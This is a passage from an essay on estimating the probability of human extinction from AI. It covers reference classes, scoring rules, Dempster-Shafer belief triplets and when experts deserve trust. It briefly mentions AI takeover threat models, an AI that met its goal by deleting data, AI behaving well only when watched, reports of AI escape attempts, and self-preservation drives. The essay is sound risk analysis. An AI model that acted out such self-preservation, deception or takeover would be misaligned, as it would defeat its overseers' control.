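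Thorstad gives several reasons to expect AI's growth to level off too. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research in the United States led to over 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but by 2014 their research was only an eighteenth as productive as in 1971. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, so physics limits how much smaller they can get. More computing power also adds less intelligence than one might think. The best chips have 33 million times as many transistors as the best chips of 1972, but few people would say that computers are 33 million times more intelligent.

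A single slow step can also hold everything back. If AI speeds up part of a research process, the whole process becomes faster by:

1 / (share of time still slow + share sped up / how many times faster)

Suppose AI does nine tenths of the work a thousand times faster but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, perhaps because someone has to build a power station. The overall speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1000), or a little under 10 times. If AI did its share a million times faster instead, the overall speedup would still be just under 10 times.

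Thorstad's critics can fairly reply that even a tenfold increase would compress a decade of research into a year, which might be more than governments could cope with. AI also might not need to be thousands of times more intelligent than people to defeat them, if it were somewhat more capable and ran in millions of copies. So Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion, but the reasons to doubt a catastrophe are much weaker.

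Recent evidence shows acceleration, though not an explosion. Salvaggio describes a November 2026 assessment in which METR, an independent evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code. Those figures imply that the company would have made about 1.2 years' progress in that year without the help. Anthropic commissioned the assessment and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

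Thorstad's criticism of another philosopher, David Chalmers, applies here. Chalmers argued that a modest advantage in design ability can produce a huge leap, citing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer when an average person would have invented nothing. Thorstad answers that this is one observation from the start of a growth curve, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and cannot show that growth will continue at that rate. One year of faster progress at Anthropic cannot show that either, but it does show that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which was much less clear when Thorstad was writing.

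Thorstad says that his arguments do not rule out an intelligence explosion but do put the burden of proof on those who predict one. He also makes a much stronger claim, that it "should be uncontroversial" that the hypothesis is false. This claim rests partly on the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" he means unlikely before anyone has looked at the evidence, so the principle follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose someone finds evidence that is 20 times more likely if an explosion is coming than if it isn't. A person who started at 1 in 1,000 should move only to about 2 percent, but one who started at 1 in 10 should move to 69 percent. Calling the hypothesis extraordinary therefore assumes a low starting probability, which also needs a defence.

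Thorstad has also questioned the common assumption that a higher existential risk makes prevention more valuable. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) introduces this work by noting that some scholars put the total risk this century, from all causes, at 1 in 6. Thorstad shows that the assumption can fail if the risk stays the same in every later century. Removing this century's risk then adds one century to humanity's future on average, whether the risk is 20 percent per century (from four centuries to five) or 1 percent (from 99 to 100).

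The result changes if humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterwards. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis, and Thorstad discusses it in the podcast interview *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*. His argument concerns how much the distant future should count, so it does not lower anyone's p(doom). It also does not affect Jones's case for spending on AI safety, because Jones counted only people alive now.

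### Which past cases to count

Low initial estimates of the risk usually come from the outside view, which starts from the poor record of past predictions of doom. For example, some people expected Halley's Comet to bring disaster in 1910. More recently, Lambert (2026) observed in *Where I stand on RSI* that the main AI dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive when predicted. Lambert thinks the step from today's incidents to extinction "feels very religious".

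Powerful technologies have usually changed the world slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes. Humans are also hard to wipe out. They live on every continent and on remote islands, and a disaster that killed 99 percent of them would leave 80 million survivors. These points suggest starting with a very small probability and raising it only for strong evidence. Superforecasters, who often reason this way, tend to give lower estimates than specialists in AI risk.

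The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record a correct prediction of extinction. People do survive lesser disasters, and doubters have sometimes been wrong about those. The AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators still thought a severe Covid pandemic was unlikely, because the world rarely changes so fast. Others saw how quickly the virus was spreading and were right to worry.

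The bigger problem is choosing what to compare AI with. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected figures for several reference classes and used each to calculate a chance of human extinction over 50 years.

| AI resembles | Average estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Known threats such as asteroids, exploding stars and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 3.9% | 0.6 to 6.3% |
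| The arrival of a far more capable species | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |

The top and bottom averages differ more than a thousandfold. Each also depends on further choices. No invention has ever wiped out humanity, but that does not make the chance zero, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula that starts with half an imaginary extinction and half an imaginary survival. After *n* threatening inventions without an extinction, the estimate for the next one is:

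0.5 / (n + 1)

Someone who thinks nine past inventions looked threatening gets a risk of 5 percent, while someone who counts 99 gets 0.5 percent. They agree about what happened and disagree only about which inventions once seemed threatening.

In the comparison with species, the 67 percent comes from large animals that died out soon after humans arrived, but most species survived, typically with less land and smaller populations. This makes the comparison better evidence for human disempowerment than for extinction, and Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of human resources that AI would come to control are indeed much higher, at 5 to 60 percent. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gathers many cases of takeover by a more capable agent, but a list of takeovers cannot show how often more capable agents left weaker ones alone.

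Each side can keep proposing the class that suits it, which Freitas-Groff calls "reference-class tennis". He still finds the exercise useful because it shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low number. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens, a critic of Narayanan and Kapoor, suspects that their comparison is popular because people want it to be true. That may be so, but the choice of class should depend on whether AI will pursue its own goals, as animals do and power stations do not. Nobody can answer that from the outside view, because it depends on how AI works.

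Until someone answers it, neither class deserves all the weight. Suppose a person is 90 percent confident that AI belongs with the known threats and gives the other 10 percent to the arrival of a more capable species. Using the averages in the table, their estimate is:

(0.9 × 0.005) + (0.1 × 6.7) = 0.67 percent

To put the risk below LeCun's estimate of 0.01 percent, they would have to think there is less than a one in a thousand chance that the comparison with a more capable species is the right one.

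## The view that no probability estimate is justified

Anyone who estimates the risk from past cases has to decide which cases resemble AI, and the cases themselves don't determine the choice. In July 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor went further, arguing in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has justified any estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, and that governments should not base decisions on such estimates.

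Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that giving a number for the risk of extinction from AI makes it seem as well founded as estimates in fields that have a method for producing them. They don't object to putting probabilities on one-off events in general. If they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence, and they think a p(doom) deserves the same response. In their view, a forecaster can answer a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement, but none of these is available for extinction by AI.

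### Past cases, theories and guesses

A motor insurer can estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers crash. Using different records might shift the estimate by 20 percent, but it would still be good enough for setting a price. Political events are harder to estimate, though Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasters for decades, points out that even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, belonged to broader classes such as failed negotiations or countries leaving international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider AI extinction far more unusual than a Greek exit. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether superintelligent AI is possible or whether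 people would lose control of it.

Even plentiful data may not justify a probability estimate for an event far larger than any recorded. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a neat statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack wipes out humanity in the next 50 years. titotal advises readers not to take this figure seriously, because the data cover a thousandfold range of death tolls and the curve has been extended ten million times further. A tiny bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

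A good theory can support a probability estimate even when there are no past cases to draw on. In one story, Sherlock Holmes calculates that the chance of catching a suspect is exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the suspect is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Asteroid researchers have never seen an impact large enough to end civilisation, but they can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain and then estimate how much that is. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much less reliable than the ones about asteroids, and even a perfect estimate would leave open whether people could control the resulting AGI.

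Law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies that although extinction by AI has no precedent, its components do. Machines already beat people at chess and many other tasks. AI systems have pursued goals their developers did not intend, including one that learned to sort data quickly by deleting it. Humans have driven many less capable species extinct. Tokson suggests estimating the probability of each component and multiplying the results.

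Splitting an estimate into components would at least show where a person's number came from. It wouldn't make the components any better known, because a program that deletes its data shows that misalignment can happen, not how often it would happen in a superintelligence. If the evidence leaves each of three components anywhere between 10 and 90 percent, their product could be anywhere between 0.1 and 73 percent.

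This leaves judgement as the basis for an estimate, which Narayanan and Kapoor call guessing. They read the reasons that forecasters gave in a long tournament on existential risk and found speculation that anyone might produce. Forecasters suggested that AI might persuade people to give it control of critical systems, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or look for resources in space and leave Earth alone. The forecasters mostly did not use quantitative models.

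Guesses also depend on how the question is asked. The public's median estimate of extinction risk was more than half a million times lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages, so at least one of the two answers must be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

titotal suspects that modesty pushes many estimates up. He imagines a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99 percent sure that Yellowstone will not have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. Ed says 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. People who know little about AI may arrive at 5 percent in the same way.

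Most of us trust some judgements we cannot check, because the person making them has often been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past accuracy doesn't help us judge extinction forecasts either, because it is too little evidence of how well someone predicts rare events. Assessing their argument requires knowing how forecasts are scored.

### Two ways to score a forecast

A scoring rule grades a forecast against the outcome, and a badly designed one rewards dishonesty. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a popular forecasting website, describes a rule in which your score is the probability you gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose you are asked whether a fair die will land on six. You believe the chance is 17 percent, and saying so would score 0.72 on average, but saying 5 percent would score 0.80. A rule is called *proper* if people get their best average score by stating what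 they believe.

The logarithmic score and the Brier score are both proper. For a forecast *f*, they are:

Logarithmic score = ln(*f*) if the event happens, or ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithmic score is never above zero, and higher is better. The Brier score is a penalty, so lower is better. The table shows both scores for small probabilities.

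| Forecast | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event | Brier, no event | Brier, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.01 | −4.6 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.1% | −0.001 | −6.9 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |
| 1 in a million | −0.000001 | −13.8 | Almost 0 | Almost 1 |

Rare events usually don't happen, and then forecasts of 1 percent and one in a million both get nearly perfect scores. If one does happen, the logarithmic score penalizes the one-in-a-million forecast three times as heavily as the 1 percent forecast, while the Brier score penalizes them almost equally. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

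A forecast that most people would call worse can get a better Brier score. In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2004) considers an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance. One forecaster calls it impossible and another says 1 in 400. On average, the first gets the better Brier score. Under the logarithmic score, that forecaster gets minus infinity if the event happens, and no later success can make up for it.

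Narayanan and Kapoor think this penalty encourages unsure forecasters to give high estimates. They are partly right, because a person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or one in a million does best by reporting the average, about 0.5 percent, which is five thousand times the lower figure. The average is the right number for a cost-benefit calculation, but it misleads readers who mistake it for the value the forecaster considers most likely.

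### Two forecasters who differ only on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against track records rests partly on a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both know these probabilities. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1 percent chance.

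F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to give F a 95 percent chance of outscoring G with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that if someone consistently overestimates rare risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable".

The figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, and Metaculus's Peer score compares people who forecast the same question. If F and G shared questions, the figures would be very different.

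Take the logarithmic score first. When an event's true probability *p* is below 1 percent, F beats G on average by:

*p* × ln(*p* / 0.01) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) / 0.99)

On all other questions they give the same forecast and tie. Averaging over every probability from 0 to 1 gives F an advantage of about:

0.01² / 4 = 0.000025 per question

This is tiny, because F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and on those questions G is off by an average of half a percentage point.

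Luck can easily hide it, since G scores better whenever one of the rare events happens. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the average and variance of the difference between two forecasters' scores on one question. Variance measures how widely results scatter. For F and G, the variance is also about 0.01² / 4, so its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.005.

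Over *N* questions, F's expected lead grows in proportion to *N*, but the scatter grows only with the square root of *N*. If the totals follow a bell curve, F has a 95 percent chance of being ahead once the expected lead is 1.645 times the scatter:

*N* × 0.000025 = 1.645 × 0.005 × √*N*

*N* = (1.645 × 0.005 / 0.000025)² ≈ 108,000

So F needs roughly 100,000 questions, a thousandth of the number Narayanan and Kapoor give. The exact number is a little higher, because the bell curve is only approximate here. Most of those questions are useless, because F and G agree on 99 percent of them. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough.

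When F and G answer different questions, one of them may simply get easier ones. F's own score then varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.5, a hundred times larger than before. Allowing for the same variation in G's score raises this to 0.71, and the calculation becomes:

*N* = (1.645 × 0.71 / 0.000025)² ≈ 2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor left out constant factors, so their figure of a hundred million is too low for the case they describe. The same method works for the Brier score, where F's average advantage is 0.01³ / 3.

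| What F and G answer | Questions needed, logarithmic | Questions needed, Brier |
|---|---|---|
| The same questions, with probabilities from 0 to 1 | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| The same questions, all below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |
| Different questions | 2 billion each | 2 trillion each |

With shared questions, the Brier score does about as well as the logarithmic score. It gives F a much smaller advantage, but it also reduces the scatter.

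### What a track record could show

In principle, asking a forecaster about a thousand rare events can reveal a habit of overestimating rare risks. That is a lot of events, but some fields can make that many forecasts. Seismologists divide a region into small cells and forecast the chance of an earthquake in each, so they have many low probabilities to grade. Serafini and colleagues test scoring rules on a probability of 1 in 1,000, which is close to the estimate for the area around L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before an earthquake struck there.

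In practice, the comparison between F and G would still be fragile, because it would depend on the roughly five events out of a thousand that happened. The calculation also treats the events as independent, but twenty questions about whether the same war will spread provide much less evidence than twenty unrelated ones. Even ordinary forecasting skill takes a long time to detect. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes a simulation in which 100 shared questions were usually too few to show a statistically significant difference between a perfect forecaster and a considerably worse one.

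Larger errors are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster assigns 1 percent to hundreds of events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. If none of the first 300 happens, the record looks suspicious, because 1 percent would be right only if a 5 percent chance had come up (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the same reasoning, it takes about 30,000 questions to show that 1 in 10,000 is too high. LeCun puts the risk from AI below 1 in 10,000, so no realistic record could show that he is good at estimating probabilities that small. Metaculus does not accept forecasts below 0.1 percent, so nobody could build such a record there.

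The thought experiment therefore doesn't prove what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted, but they have a better argument that needs no arithmetic. If someone with a superb record of predicting elections announced, without giving any evidence, that aliens would land within a year, hardly anyone would start preparing, because skill at predicting elections has so little to do with aliens. Similarly, good forecasts of a thousand earthquakes would show skill at forecasting earthquakes. Somebody would still have to explain why that skill should carry over to forecasting extinction from AI, and I know of no scoring rule that could do that.

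People who hold this view worry less about the long wait for results. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers, so nobody has to wait until 2100. It worked as well as ordinary scoring on some practical questions, such as the effects of Covid policies. But forecasters who have no evidence can still predict one another by copying the last published median, and their agreement would look like knowledge.

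Narayanan and Kapoor do see a use for forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs, provided the questions are about something that matters. Such milestones come often enough for people to build up a relevant record. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in exams.

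### The case for giving numbers anyway

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, defended numerical estimates in a reply to the 2024 essay. Words such as "negligible" mean different things to different people, and numbers help them find out where they disagree. Hickman imagines an optimist who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and a pessimist who puts it at 10 percent. Both would worry more if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The optimist gives this a 1 percent chance and would raise their risk estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The pessimist gives it an 80 percent chance and would raise theirs only to 10.2 percent. From these numbers, each learns what the other expects and what would surprise them.

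The example makes Hickman's case better than she seems to have intended, because the optimist's numbers are inconsistent. The possibility of a cyberattack followed by a catastrophe already contributes a risk of:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

The optimist's total cannot be lower than one in 100,000, but the optimist's estimate of one in a million is ten times lower. Nobody would have noticed this inconsistency if the optimist had said "negligible" throughout instead of giving numbers.

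However, a person's estimates could all be consistent with one another and still all be wrong. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that a p(doom) describes the person who holds it, not the world.

Hickman also values watching how estimates change. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine. On 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, they gave 70 percent. Newspaper commentators disagreed over the same weeks about whether Russia would invade. But news about Ukraine arrived daily, and the question was soon settled. Narayanan and Kapoor object that there is very little evidence about AI that could move anyone's estimate in either direction.

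Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events before the 2024 essay appeared. His Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* compares a fair coin with one that is biased in an unknown direction. The chance of heads is 50 percent for both, though we know much more about the fair coin. Alexander argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much anyone knows, and that people can ask how much evidence is behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this argument and largely agree with it, but they object to using such numbers to justify policy.

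Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, reply that people have to act, and that their actions imply probabilities whether or not they state any. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, wrote that any way of setting priorities "will reflect a decision about likelihood". Suppose a pause on AI is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4 percent. A government that rejects the pause is acting as though the risk is lower, even if no official has named a figure.

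This is true, but choices usually imply only a range of probabilities. If the same government pays for safety tests that are worth their cost at any risk above 0.05 percent, its choices fit every estimate between 0.05 and 4 percent. It may also have rejected the pause for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as a belief that it has no right to impose one.

Refusing to give a number can also hide an assumption. Aryeh Englander raised this problem in the comments on the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, by questioning Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that restrictions would backfire. Another reader felt that the essay implied throughout that the risk was low. Its discussion of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gives that reader some support. Khan had called a p(doom) of 15 percent optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that this was about a thousand times higher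 than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their limit near 0.015 percent. They were explaining the term rather than estimating the risk, but they still used probabilities to do it.

In another comment, a reader asks what officials should do if many national security experts put the chance of Russia using nuclear weapons next year at 5 percent. It would be foolish to ignore the experts because the figure was unscientific, and sensible to ask what they had seen. That seems right for AI researchers too, but it treats the number only as a reason to look for evidence, which Narayanan and Kapoor could accept.

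### Separating evidence from ignorance

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) shares some of Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts but proposes better questions instead of saying nothing. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up how likely an event is, how much evidence there is for it, and how far the evidence rules it out.

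If you have seen only three of a die's six faces, one with a star and two blank, you might put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star. But you know only that at least one of the six faces has a star, and as many as four could, because all three hidden faces might have stars.

Lohn uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematics of evidence in which the 1/6 is the *Belief* in a star and the 4/6 is its *Plausibility*. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. If you turned over the hidden faces, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be the same number.

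Lohn suggests writing a person's view of an AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The die would be [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and he calculates probability by leaving the ignorance out:

*p* = C / (C + N)

Two people can then give the same probability and mean very different things. One holds [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]:

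0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75) = 0.25

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.003) = 0.25

Two people might both tell a pollster that the probability of a catastrophe is 25 percent. The first claims to know everything relevant and thinks the future is like a weighted die, so the Belief and the Plausibility are both 25 percent. The second has almost no evidence, and what little there is favors no catastrophe by three to one, so the Belief is 0.1 percent and the Plausibility 99.7 percent. A minister who heard only "25 percent" might prepare for a known danger when it was more urgent to find out whether the danger existed.

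People who give very different probabilities can also agree about more than they realise. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Lohn shows that the triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures. Both groups would then see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. This is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the groups for their triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too. He wants officials to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it.

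Those are good questions, but the formula that converts the answers to a probability is less convincing. Someone with a tiny amount of evidence for a catastrophe and none against it would hold [0.001, 0, 0.999], which the formula converts to a probability of 100 percent. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], it gives no answer. Another reasonable method would split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, but it would give the person at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] a probability of about 50 percent instead of 25.

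### Combining experts who conflict

Lohn illustrates conflicting evidence with characters from the board game Cluedo. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80 percent reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. This gives the jury 80 percent Belief in his guilt but not 20 percent Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable accusation is no evidence either way. Then Miss Scarlett, who is 75 percent reliable, accuses Professor Plum. If only one person did it, the two witnesses cannot both be right, and the jury needs a way to handle the contradiction.

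Lohn combines two AI experts' estimates by multiplying them. If expert A gives a catastrophe a 15 percent chance, expert B gives it 20 percent, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe, their triplets (for, against, unknown) are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Their agreement on a catastrophe gets 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe gets 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them, which *Dempster's rule* discards before scaling up the rest and *Yager's rule* counts as ignorance.

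An analyst might also think that A and B know less than they claim. If the analyst trusts each of them only 30 percent, the analyst multiplies their numbers for and against by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance. If the experts have merely interpreted the same articles differently, Lohn recommends *logarithmic pooling*, which produces a kind of average.

| What A's 15% and B's 20% leave over | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
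|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, with each expert trusted 30% | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same, with each expert trusted 30% | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same, with each expert trusted 30% | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

An analyst can get a Belief of 3 percent or 32 percent from the same two expert opinions, depending on which rule they use and how they treat the leftover percentages. These choices affect the result more than the opinions do.

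Estimates of 15 and 20 percent can combine to make 4.2 percent because, as Lohn notes, the method in effect starts from a probability of 50 percent. It therefore treats each estimate as evidence against a catastrophe, and the two together as stronger evidence. But if A and B had both started at 1 percent, and separate evidence had raised one to 15 and the other to 20, Bayes' rule would combine their estimates to make about 81 percent. Nobody can tell which calculation to use without knowing where the experts started.

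Lohn acknowledges that no rule for combining judgments suits every case and that some give paradoxical results. In a well-known example, one doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99 percent sure of concussion, while each allows a 1 percent chance of a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, so it becomes certain under Dempster's rule. Lohn also admits that asking for Belief and Plausibility is still an attempt "to quantify the unknowable". Forecasters have had far more practice with probabilities, so their triplets might be less accurate. He defends triplets mainly as a clearer way to describe a risk, and that narrower argument is persuasive.

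### Ranges instead of single numbers

A simpler way to admit ignorance is to give a range of probabilities, which philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probability. Someone who cannot tell from the evidence whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 20 percent gives that range instead of a single number. Belief and Plausibility can sometimes be interpreted as the two ends of such a range, but Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail when experts conflict.

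A range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. Someone who puts the risk between 0.1 and 20 percent should support safety tests that are worthwhile if the risk is above 0.05 percent, and oppose a badly enforced ban that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 40 percent. But the range doesn't settle whether to support a pause that is worthwhile only above 4 percent. Some people would consider it honest to leave that question open. Others would reply that the government must still either impose the pause or not, and that either choice will look like a judgment about whether the risk is above 4 percent.

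If nobody can justify an estimate of 5 percent, it isn't obvious how anyone could justify the ends of a range from 0.1 to 20 percent. A range of 0 to 100 percent avoids this problem, but no amount of research could change it. Suppose researchers find evidence that is 20 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a range of 0.1 to 20 percent becomes about 2 to 83 percent, but a range of 0 to 100 percent stays the same.

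## Whose expertise counts

People who cannot calculate a risk themselves usually ask an expert. But they can find a distinguished expert to support almost any estimate of the risk from AI, so they need to know when to trust an expert's judgement and how to choose between experts who disagree.

### When intuition deserves trust

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), tried to work out when people should rely on a professional's intuition. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied fire commanders, who often knew almost at once how to tackle a fire. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, even after the training school's results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

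To their surprise, they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses in a newborn unit could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests did. Sick babies show early signs, and the nurses had seen many babies and soon found out which were ill. A share trader also gets plenty of feedback but has no reliable cues, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

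An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, people tend to feel confident when their information fits together well, even if the information is bad. Yampolskiy and LeCun are both extremely confident, but that is no reason to give either's view more weight.

When the available evidence predicts an outcome only weakly, a simple formula often predicts better than an expert because it weighs that evidence the same way every time. A review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, found that formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63 and less accurate in only 8. But building such a formula requires a large set of similar cases, and AI has never caused an extinction.

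### From building AI to predicting extinction

An expert can be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Auditors may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. People described as AI experts do at least five kinds of work, which meet the two conditions to very different degrees.

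| Work | Reliable cues | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Building models | Many | Minutes to months |
| Testing models | Many for ability, fewer for behaviour outside the test | Usually quick, but some mistakes stay hidden |
| Studying alignment | Some in present systems, unknown in superhuman ones | Weeks for present systems, none for superhuman ones |
| Forecasting AI progress | Some | Months to years |
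| Predicting extinction | Unknown | None |

An engineer who changes how a model trains can often see within hours whether its errors have fallen, and may do this thousands of times in a career, so the engineer's hunches about what to try next may reflect real skill. A tester quickly learns how many problems a model can solve, but may never find out whether it behaves well only because it is being watched. Alignment researchers can check whether a method makes a current model more honest, but not whether it would work on a system able to outwit them.

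Nobody has practice predicting extinction from AI, so skill at building AI models does not automatically make someone good at it. A car engine designer can explain why an engine overheats but cannot predict how many people will die on the roads in 2050, because that also depends on drivers, speed limits and hospitals. Similarly, the risk from AI depends on what companies and governments do.

Kahneman and Klein think long-term political forecasting is close to impossible, and ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao might just as easily have been born girls. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that extinction is easy to predict, even without foreseeing the events that lead to it. That is a fair reply, because the two conditions apply to intuition and not to explicit reasoning. Astronomers, for example, can calculate an asteroid's path without having seen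 an impact. But if an expert relies on reasoning, we have to judge the argument itself, which would be just as good if a non-expert had made it.

Technical knowledge settles some parts of the dispute. Anyone who understands how training works knows that a company can't look up an AI's goals in its code, and that an ordinary chatbot doesn't rewrite itself as it talks, because its internal numbers normally stay fixed after training. People who know how a test was run can explain what its result means. If a newspaper reports that an AI tried to escape, for example, they can check whether its instructions told it to pursue its goal at any cost.

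Knowing how neural networks learn doesn't settle whether training like today's would give a far more capable system dangerous goals, whether people would notice in time, or whether they could stop it. Hinton and LeCun both have this knowledge in depth, and they still disagree about the danger. LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when the table is pushed. Chatbots proved him wrong, but nobody can test his estimate of extinction in the same way.

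### Tools and agents

Experts in machine learning might still be better judges of the danger than other people if they knew the arguments about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many do not know them. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 of them (about 10 percent) took part. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

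Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers fell into two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals also tended to think humans could always turn off an AI that misbehaved, and that others overstated the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People in the other cluster tended towards the "uncontrollable agent" view, that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

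These are clusters of beliefs, and the participants do not divide neatly into two camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20 percent agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since people can exaggerate a danger that still deserves attention.

The next table gives average answers by occupation, where 1 means strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement.

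| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| People can always turn off AIs that misbehave | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

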